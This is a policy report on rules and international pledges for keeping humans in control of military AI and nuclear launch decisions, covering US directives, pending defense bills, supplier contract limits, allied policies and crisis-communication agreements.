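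The United States cannot recall or destroy its land-based or submarine-launched nuclear missiles after launch, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms. Blair thinks an order to cancel a launch would almost certainly reach the crews too late to stop it. Test missiles carry devices that can destroy them in flight, but putting these devices on real weapons would give an enemy a way to disable the missiles. In peacetime American missiles are aimed at the open ocean, which limits the harm from an accidental launch. This gives no protection if a president orders a launch because of a false warning, since the crews can switch to real targets almost at once.

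### Which states have lengthened the time

Since 1998, Britain's missile submarines have patrolled at several days' notice to fire instead of a few minutes', though other countries cannot easily verify this. The United States took its bombers off constant alert in 1991, and Bruce Blair estimates that loading their nuclear weapons would take 12 to 24 hours. Its silo missiles remain ready, and Congress now requires at least 400 land-based missiles to be on alert. President Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning and to find ways to lengthen decision time, but Blair found that exercises still put the president under the same pressure.

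Russia's position is less clear. Podvig says its standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions, yet its published doctrine lists reliable data about a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. China seems to be shortening its decision time. It long kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles, but Gebara (2026) told the US Congress that it was shifting toward launch on warning.

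Governments can also make better use of the time leaders already have to decide. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents, key advisers often failed to join the president's emergency call in time. Chambers and colleagues recommend regular practice for senior advisers, most of whom have had little exposure to nuclear decisions. Such practice would be cheap and would help a president question a false warning, even if no country changed its forces.

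## What national laws and military rules require

Most published rules on military AI apply to weapons. They usually don't cover a chatbot that identifies a ship's cargo, although its answer can lead to the same use of force. The rules also vary in how easily a government can drop them. Changing a statute takes an act of Congress, but a president can cancel an earlier president's memorandum with a signature, and a defense secretary can rewrite most of the department's internal rules.

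### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version and binds the whole department. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

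The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and some senior officials think the country may have to build them if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The wording is vague because a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles and a drone hunting vehicles near a town need different amounts of supervision. But the vagueness also makes the rule hard to break, because an official can nearly always argue that the level of judgment was appropriate.

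In the United States, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles don't need this review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

Enforcement is almost entirely internal. By law, the department must tell congressional committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves. But DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) points out that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

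None of these requirements applied to the chatbot in the Chinese ship episode, because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". For autonomous weapons, it requires data sources to be, where appropriate, "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". If the intelligence software had met this standard, officers could more easily have traced the report back to the ship's manifest.

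Simply extending the directive to chatbots would not work well, though. The review suits a product with a fixed job, such as a missile that looks for radar stations. An analyst can ask a chatbot anything, and three senior officials can't approve each question in advance. A rule for chatbots would have to govern what people do with the answers. Even for weapons, Tan (2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and calls for updated definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

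On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but as of December, the 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version.

Senator Gallego (2026) of Arizona wrote to the Pentagon in June asking how the new version would prevent friendly-fire incidents, including those caused by software that recommends targets. After such an incident, an ally might stop American forces from using its bases or airspace. Gallego warned that this possibility gives an adversary a reason to cause an incident deliberately, by manipulating systems the military has adopted in a hurry. An adversary could use the same method to get American forces to attack a third country.

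### A nuclear statute and a canceled memorandum

Section 1638 of the 2025 US defense authorization act, the annual law in which Congress sets military policy, declares that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the validation of communications from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". Because the section is a statute, a president cannot cancel it alone.

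The section protects the check that an order is genuine but does not mention the check that an attack is real, so crews who carried out an order based on a false warning would still comply with it. It also sets no penalty and creates no inspector. It is a weak safeguard against a machine's error but a useful obstacle to an automated launch system, because a future government could not adopt one without openly contradicting the law.

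The framework accompanying National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, applied to the military and the intelligence agencies. It repeated the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and it required intelligence analysis based solely on AI to carry a warning to readers. For other risky uses, agencies had to test their systems, train their operators and keep a list of the uses. Each agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these requirements.

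Trump's memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The false report about the Chinese ship dates from the spring, so the framework was almost certainly still in force when the analyst wrote it. The rule still did not produce a warning, and the framework's cancellation can't explain the episode.

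EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of the administration's move towards a more cautious approach to AI.

The text gives some support to both. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for how their people use them. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which would not help with a plausible false answer unless somebody noticed it was false. The 2024 framework listed prohibited uses, while the new memorandum mostly instructs officials to write policies later. It gave them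 90 days to produce a policy for governing AI in national security systems, with a classified annex. Either document could restore the warning requirement, but the public would not know if the annex did so.

EPIC is right about what the government removed, at least on false intelligence. The old rule was narrow and apparently ineffective, but an inspector could have used it to ask why the report had no warning, which is harder to do under a general duty to use reliable systems.

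### The strategy for faster adoption

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of 9 January 2026 bears on AI-supplied information more than any other American document, since one of its main aims is to give chatbots to the whole workforce quickly. It calls for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and creates a board that can waive internal requirements that slow adoption, unless a statute imposes them. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also instructed the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

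Critics of the strategy sometimes underestimate the problems with slow approval, which can leave staff with an old model that makes more mistakes than the current one, or tempt them to use an unapproved tool on their own phones. But a month is very little time to learn how a new model fails, particularly on questions that depend on classified data. Because a board can waive internal rules, safeguards that Congress has put into a statute also have an extra advantage.

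Congress had already added some requirements in the authorization act for 2026. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes two. Senior Pentagon officials must form a steering committee on policy for advanced AI, and the department must develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses. The second requirement can cover a general chatbot, which the weapons directive does not. Even a good assessment would not show whether a particular answer was right, so someone would still have to check that answer against the source document.

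### What the 2027 defense bill would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the 2027 authorization act on 10 June 2026. Liang reports that the draft would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added this principle. The draft is more specific than the directive about what the principle requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

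The same draft would require the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. A military could use a great deal of AI and still supervise it well, but it would need many more testers. The draft assigns much of the testing to the department's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

It is unclear whether the Senate draft would cover a chatbot. The committee based much of its text on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill applies to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, and would require designs that let analysts, commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. It would also require monitoring for changes in a system's data that could make it fail, which might have helped with the outdated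 record of the school in Minab. But its exceptions include "systems that are not weapon systems", the same phrase that keeps chatbots out of the directive. The bill introduces these as exceptions for autonomous weapons, so a lawyer could argue that the phrase does not remove AI capabilities from the bill, though Congress could make that argument unnecessary by deleting that line.

The House committee would leave more of the details to the Pentagon, but would have it write rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He argues that planning used to involve many people with different expertise who checked one another's work, while an AI system doing the same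 job lets people see almost nothing of how it reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, supports legislative oversight but worries that Congress would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

Other members of Congress have proposed their own bills. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill (2026) lists intelligence support for lethal targeting and time-sensitive decision support among the "high-consequence" uses of military AI. Liang notes that the bill would also ban AI from nuclear weapons targeting, which the committee's draft would not.

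The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that two Democrats and a Republican introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, comes closest to requiring independent corroboration. For five years, the military would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The military could not use a second chatbot to confirm the first. The check might still not be independent, because a person might use the same outdated database that the AI had used.

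The table applies the main proposals to the Chinese ship.

| Proposal | Source | Effect on the Chinese ship episode |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervision and a means of stopping the system | Senate committee | Little, because people could already stop the operation |
| Records of how a system selected a target | Senate committee | Useful for tracing the claim, if the law treated the chatbot as a covered system and the ship as a target |
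| A repository of failures and near misses | Senate committee | None beforehand, but other commands could have learned from it afterwards |
| A ban on AI decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons | Senate committee | None |
| Rules for AI meant to influence decisions about force | House committee | Possibly some, though the chatbot was a general tool and nobody may have meant it for this purpose |
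| A check of AI-generated targets against a source that is not AI | Separate House bill | Probably none, because the bill concerns lethal force and a boarding is not supposed to kill anyone |

The repository is the most promising of the Senate provisions. CNN's sources mentioned earlier errors of the same kind, and a command that had read about them might have checked its own reports more carefully. The repository would also give Congress a count of near misses, which nobody outside the military has now. Its value would depend on officers admitting mistakes, so the Pentagon would have to avoid punishing people who reported them. US civil aviation has had such a system since the 1970s, which gives pilots who report their own errors partial protection from penalties.

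No version of the defense bill seems to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) went onto the Senate's calendar on 15 June. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of military spending that Senate Republicans released in November, still refers to the authorization act by its Senate bill number. Congress often finishes these acts in December, after negotiators from the two chambers agree on a single text. The negotiators could keep the Senate's repository and the House's wider coverage, or drop both.

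### The senators' request for an investigation

Both committees wrote their drafts before the public knew about the Chinese ship. In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to let inspectors general investigate that episode and the Minab strike. Inspectors general are internal watchdogs who report to both Congress and their agency heads. The senators also asked whether other serious AI targeting failures had gone undisclosed.

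In their letter, which IANS quotes at length, they write that no report an agency distributes should contain "AI-generated errors", particularly if it could prompt an attack on "a nuclear-armed adversary". No agency could guarantee this, any more than it could guarantee reports without human errors. But the standard is a sensible guide to which reports need the most checking, and it covers the situation that the weapons rules miss.

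The senators asked for "unrestricted access" for the inspectors. The request matters because the law lets a defense secretary block an inspector general's investigation of sensitive operations or intelligence on national security grounds, though the secretary must then give Congress the reasons. It is unclear whether Hegseth or Clayton has answered. An investigation could settle basic facts about the ship, such as who approved the flight and whether a required check or an officer's private doubt exposed the error. Warner, Reed and Coons are Democrats in a Senate with a Republican majority, so they can't compel answers on their own.

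### Limits in suppliers' contracts

A company that sells an AI model can also restrict its use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as explaining that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

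The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access for lawful purposes. Its officials argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a private company should not be able to veto operations that elected leaders have approved. They also said they had no plans to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic then went to court. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions "unprecedented" and coercive, and the three senators call them "harassment".

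Each side has a good point. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a military that plans around a product needs to know that the supplier won't withdraw it during a war. But a developer may know better than its customer how a model fails, and companies in other industries normally refuse to sell a product for a use it can't safely perform. The Pentagon also said it did not want either use, which makes it harder to see why two written exceptions would have endangered operations. The Pentagon's best answer is that the exceptions might be hard to interpret in an emergency, when an officer would not want to consult a company's lawyers.

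The June memorandum largely adopts the Pentagon's position. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, a company could not withdraw a model on its own even if it had safety concerns. This protects troops from losing a tool during an operation, but it could also delay repairs, since a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would need the government's approval to make a substantial change. Unlike the demand for "any lawful use", the memorandum does not rule out usage limits that both sides accept before delivery.

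OpenAI accepted a different arrangement with the Pentagon around the time of the dispute. Its published wording lets the Pentagon use its system for all lawful purposes, but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. The protection therefore depends largely on the directive, which does not define its key term. OpenAI's wording cites the 2023 version of the directive by date, which may give the company an argument if the Pentagon weakens the next version.

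Some members of Congress want to replace these company limits with law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate draft would ban using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States, or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The two bans are close to Anthropic's own refusals, though the second is looser. A statute would bind every supplier, so the limits would not depend on one company's willingness to lose a customer.

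Neither of Anthropic's limits would have applied in the case of the Chinese ship, whichever company made the chatbot, because an analyst who asks about a foreign cargo is not spying on Americans or operating an autonomous weapon. A contract could forbid using an unchecked answer as grounds for force, but the supplier would probably not detect a breach on a classified network. Suppliers can do more through design, for example by making the model link each factual claim to its source.

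### Britain, Germany and China

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, is broader than the American directive. It applies to AI across British defense, including software that only gives advice. It requires teams to assess a system's ethical and safety risks throughout its life and to decide how much human involvement its use needs. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for this, and riskier projects go to higher authorities. In a separate 2022 policy, Britain promises to keep nuclear weapons under human political control at all times.

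A British analyst's chatbot would therefore come under the rules, at least if the ministry had supplied it. But the publication is an internal instruction, like the American directive, and it mostly governs how teams develop and manage systems. It does not appear to require an officer to confirm an AI-generated claim before using force. The team that assessed an approved writing assistant might never have considered that an analyst would use it to identify a cargo.

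Germany regulates the decision to use force more tightly than it regulates the technology. Under a law from 2005, the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends armed forces on an operation abroad. In an emergency it can send them first and seek consent afterwards, and parliament can order the forces home. The law applies whether the information behind the operation came from a person or a machine. The Constitutional Court can also enforce the requirement for consent. In 2008 it ruled that the government should have obtained parliament's consent before German crews flew in NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey in 2003, during the Iraq war.

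Even so, parliament approves a mission, often for a year at a time, and does not review each act. In November 2020, German troops enforcing the arms embargo on Libya boarded a Turkish cargo ship, the *Roseline A*, on suspicion that it was carrying weapons. The European headquarters in charge had waited several hours for Turkey to object, but the objection arrived after the boarding had begun. The troops then stopped their search, having found no weapons. Turkey protested angrily, but as a NATO ally it had strong reasons not to fight Germany. The mission had parliamentary approval, a legal basis and a waiting period, but only better information about the cargo could have prevented it from putting armed troops on another state's ship for what seems to have been no good reason.

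China publishes much less about its military. Since September 2025, it has required online services to label AI-generated text, images and video. These regulations are stricter than anything the United States requires of its intelligence reports, but they apply to services for the public and do not appear to cover the armed forces' tools. The constitution gives the National People's Congress the power to decide on war and peace, though in practice the Communist Party's leaders control the military through the Central Military Commission. No published Chinese rule seems to require officers to check an AI-generated claim before acting on it.

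China or any other country may have a secret rule. American rules of engagement are mostly secret, and governments have good reasons to hide exactly when their forces may shoot. They have less reason to hide a requirement that officers open the original source of a claim, since an adversary would gain little from knowing it. Publishing the requirement might even reassure other states.

In the table, "in force" covers policies and internal orders as well as laws.

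| Safeguard | United States | Britain | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision to launch nuclear weapons | In force as policy; a ban on AI launch decisions is proposed | In force as policy | Has no nuclear weapons of its own | No public rule found, though only the chairman of the Central Military Commission is thought to have the authority |
| Human judgment over autonomous weapons | In force; a stronger version is proposed | In force as policy | In force as policy | No public rule found |
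| Check on AI-generated information before using force | General intelligence standards are in force; rules specific to AI are proposed | General rules for military AI are in force; no specific check found | No public rule found | No public rule found |
| More than one authority for starting hostilities | In force under the War Powers Resolution, with disputed limits; a second approval for nuclear first use is proposed | No legal requirement; the House of Commons usually debates major operations | In force; parliament must consent | In force on paper for declaring war; nothing found for smaller acts |
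| Higher approval for more dangerous acts | In force, mostly secret | In force, mostly secret | In force, mostly secret | No public rule found |
| Minimum time to check before acting | No public rule found | No general rule found, but missile submarines are at several days' notice to fire | No public rule found | No public rule found |
| Central record of AI failures and near misses | Proposed | No public rule found | No public rule found | No public rule found |

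## What states have promised one another

A government that keeps strict rules for its own forces can still end up in a war because another state made a mistake, so states have a reason to exchange promises about military AI. Their clearest promises are about launching nuclear weapons. They have promised much less about the information that leads people to use force.

### The nuclear pledges, word by word

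The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. All seven support human control in some form, but only some of their statements cover the information a leader receives.

| Who and when | What people must control | Does this reach AI-supplied information? |
|---|---|---|
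| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Pakistan, in reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No, though Pakistan also endorsed a 2024 text with the "informing and executing" wording |
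| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | No |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Probably not |
| United States, May 2026 | "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | "the field of nuclear weapons", where human judgment plays "a decisive role" | Unclear |

Suppose an AI program combines satellite and radar data, wrongly reports an attack, and convinces a president to launch. The launch would comply with the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, because a human made the decision. It would also comply with China's 2025 white paper, which calls for human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", because a launch that the leadership orders is authorized. Under the 2022 wording, people would also have had to control the steps that produced the warning.

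Even the 2022 wording can be read loosely. It promises human "control and involvement", but an officer who forwarded a warning without reading it could count as involved. It covers only "critical" actions, and a government might realise that labelling an object in a satellite photograph was critical only after the label proved wrong. None of the pledges requires a second source of information.

The American statement of May 2026 drops the phrase "all actions critical to" and promises a human in the loop "in all cases". The Arms Control Association treats the policy as unchanged, and the Trump administration may have intended no change. But the old wording required a person at every critical action, while the new wording could require only one, somewhere between the software and the president. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it describes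 a weapon that needs an operator to select and authorize specific targets.

India's wording is in one way broader than the Biden–Xi statement, because decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons could include moving them or raising their alert level. Either step may frighten an opponent long before anyone considers a launch. Russia's wording is broader still, but it is so vague that nobody could show that Russia had broken it.

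Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the Biden–Xi statement "a valuable first step". It was China's first such commitment with the United States, and a narrow sentence was probably easier to agree on. But they also write that the Pentagon is adopting AI mainly for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and giving less priority to its use in nuclear operations. If so, the two governments promised human control over the step where AI is least likely to replace people soon.

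AI already helps to inform US nuclear forces. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March that AI was "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". The American promise about "informing" therefore applies to current work. China has made no equivalent promise.

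### Texts on other uses of force

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States wrote and launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI, partly to reduce automation bias. This training is meant for users like the analyst in the US armed forces who believed the chatbot about the Chinese ship. The declaration is voluntary, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia.

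An early draft of the declaration promised human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but Kimball points out that the published version does not. Kimball also writes that diplomatic work on these principles has stalled under the second Trump administration.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, has produced three texts. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a *Blueprint for Action*, which restored the "informing and executing" wording for nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did.

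The texts became more specific while the most powerful states dropped out. Kimball partly blames the breadth of the agenda, which runs from AI safety and innovation to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the texts rely on abstract language about "responsibility" and may obscure duties that states already have under international law. Both criticisms are fair, but the United States and China might still have dropped out if the text had been narrower or stricter.

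The UN General Assembly has passed non-binding resolutions on the same subject. Khachatryan's *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* describes Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which affirms that the laws of war apply at every stage of a military AI system's life. It passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed and 5 abstentions. The resolution asked states for their views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, so it covers decision-support systems, but it adds no rules about them to existing law.

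A follow-up, Resolution 80/58 of 2025, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. In its briefing for these meetings, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system, including a chatbot, as the basis for choosing targets. It also argued that, because the laws of war require an attacker to take "feasible" precautions, a military that adopts AI to speed up its attacks cannot then cite lack of time as an excuse for not checking. That requirement applies to attacks within a war, while the decision to start one comes mainly under the UN Charter, which does not describe how carefully a government must check its facts.

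The moratorium would have covered the target list that included the school in Minab. It might not have covered the Chinese ship, since the Americans planned to board it, not attack it. States already using AI for targeting are very unlikely to accept the moratorium, and Kimball describes the June exchanges as inconclusive.

Resolution 80/23, also from 2025, deals with AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems remain under human control and do not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. About 115 states voted for it, but more than 40 abstained, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. The call for published policies is sensible because they would at least show how each government interprets its own pledge. However, a president could still act on a false warning from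 an AI system without breaking the rule on autonomous decisions.

The newest process covers only autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for them. The Science Diplomat reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules. A treaty limited to such weapons would not cover a chatbot that advises a person.

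### What the nuclear powers discussed in autumn 2026

Officials from the five states that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers met in New York in the week of 5 October. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), none of the five governments has published what the officials discussed. In April, France, which chairs the group, had announced topics for the year, including "measures to reduce strategic risks", nuclear testing and the production of material for weapons. France did not list AI separately, though the officials may have discussed it.

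On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and released a declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. AI is not among the declaration's main points as listed in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The dialogue has "no date, venue, or agenda", according to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026). Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

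Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Reuters reported his interview in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent gave two versions of what they agreed. The broader is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrower is that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

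This agreement goes beyond nuclear weapons, which is new for the two governments. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work. The operation against the Chinese ship would have complied with both versions, because people were involved throughout.

Washington and Beijing have discussed AI, but there is no public evidence that the three or the five nuclear powers have discussed it together. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear issues. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February, while worry about AI has created some momentum for cooperation. China's recent conduct supports this view. It did not follow up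 on its nuclear arms control talks with the United States after November 2023, citing American arms for Taiwan, yet it agreed to the statement on AI a year later.

### Why nobody can check the pledges

Kimball thinks states could verify a freeze on launchers fairly easily, because satellites can count missile silos. Satellites cannot show, however, whether an officer or a program wrote the warning on a president's screen.

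Inspectors inside the command center would not solve the problem, because their hosts could install different software as soon as they left. A government would also have good reason to refuse the visit, since knowing how a warning system works would help an enemy deceive or disable it. And the inspectors might see an officer at every console without learning whether any of the officers ever questioned the machine's output.

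Pledges not to let machines launch missiles can be worth having even though they can't be verified, because states have little reason to break them secretly. Secretly letting unreliable software launch its missiles mostly endangers the state itself, whereas secretly exceeding a warhead limit gives it more weapons. A state might want such software to threaten others, but then it would have to tell them about it. The pledges are therefore fairly believable without inspections. This reasoning is weaker for AI that supplies information, because a faster picture of a crisis is a real advantage and a government may think its own software is good enough.

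Russia objects to stricter promises for a different reason. In December 2024 it told the UN that it considers human control over weapons with AI an important constraint, but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. It objected to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" for the same reason.

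Russia is right that the terms are vague. Two governments could promise "meaningful" control even if one gave its officers an hour to check a warning and the other gave them 20 seconds. But the sensible response would be to define them, and Russia's own promise of a "decisive role" for human judgment is no clearer. The objection also suits a government that wants to decide for itself how much control is enough.

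### What could make the promises more useful

Shared definitions would be a start, but the Arms Control Association says none exist. For example, governments could agree that "informing" covers any AI output that reaches a leader who is considering nuclear use, and that "control" means a named officer has compared that output with the original sensor data. They would still have to trust each other to comply, but each would know what the other had promised. An officer who received an unchecked warning could also cite the rule.

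States could also exchange test methods. Human Rights Watch notes that no universal standard exists for testing military AI, and recommends that states develop common good practices. Nuclear powers could share test cases without sharing software. Russia could supply the pattern of sunlight that fooled its satellite in 1983, and the United States could supply the training scenario that appeared on its screens in 1979. Each side would have a selfish reason to use the other's cases, since a false alarm in one country could destroy both. In the 1960s, American officials spoke openly about the electronic locks on their nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

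A government won't share a test that its own system fails, because the test would show an enemy how to fool that system. Well-known old cases are the easiest to share and the least likely to reveal a new weakness.

Joint fail-safe reviews could go a little further. Each country would review its own nuclear systems, as the United States has done, but would answer an agreed list of questions about AI and exchange summaries with the others. A government could leave out embarrassing answers, but its officials would still have had to look for software that their warning systems share, which is useful even if they tell nobody.

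In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome. Kimball summarizes it as a call for governments, with help from AI developers and researchers, to act now to avoid "the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations". Developers' help would be valuable because they know more than most governments about how their models fail. But that month Kimball warned an assembly of laureates outside Rome not to count on the people who run AI companies, who profit from rapid adoption.

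Kimball's own proposals are more specific. Nuclear-armed states would regularly report to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they do about the risks, and independent auditors would check their practices. They would also stop using AI to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to pick new targets after nuclear weapons had been used. The reports are the most realistic part, because a government can write one without giving outsiders access. The audits face the same difficulty as inspections, because a rival would not trust a domestic auditor and no nuclear power would admit a foreign one.

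### Hotlines, notifications and rules at sea

Other agreements take effect after something has gone wrong. They don't depend on knowing what software the other side uses, and several are decades old.

A hotline lets leaders or commanders explain an error before the other side responds to it. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages traveled. But a hotline works only if somebody answers and believes the caller. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials had trouble reaching anyone in Beijing for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

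Notification agreements oblige a state to report certain events. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each to tell the other immediately about an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Each must also report if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. This second duty is particularly useful against a machine's error, because reporting a strange object gives the other side a chance to explain it. The report also has to reach the right people, and Norway's notice about its research rocket in 1995 did not.

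Rules for encounters at sea are meant to keep crews from frightening one another. A 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies included a ban on simulated attacks on each other's ships. In 2014 more than 20 navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a voluntary code of signals and safe distances for unplanned meetings. Neither would have prevented the boarding of the Chinese ship, because it was planned and the ship was apparently not a warship. The 2014 code could have helped afterwards if Chinese warships had arrived to escort other vessels.

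### The missile that India fired by mistake

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It was almost certainly a BrahMos, a supersonic missile that India developed with Russia. It flew for about seven minutes, about four of them over Pakistan, and crashed near Mian Channu, 124 kilometers from the border. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. It later found that officers had not followed procedure, and it dismissed three of them. As far as anyone knows, no AI was involved.

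India and Pakistan had a military hotline, but India apparently didn't use it to warn Pakistan about the missile it accidentally fired into Pakistani territory on 9 March 2022. Pakistan's military announced the crash the next day, and India admitted responsibility on 11 March.

No notification agreement clearly required India to call Pakistan. A 2005 agreement between the two countries covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, but this was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile. A 2007 agreement requires immediate notice of accidents with nuclear weapons, but this missile was not a nuclear weapon. Rules for encounters at sea did not apply either. The safeguards that did apply after the error were not used.

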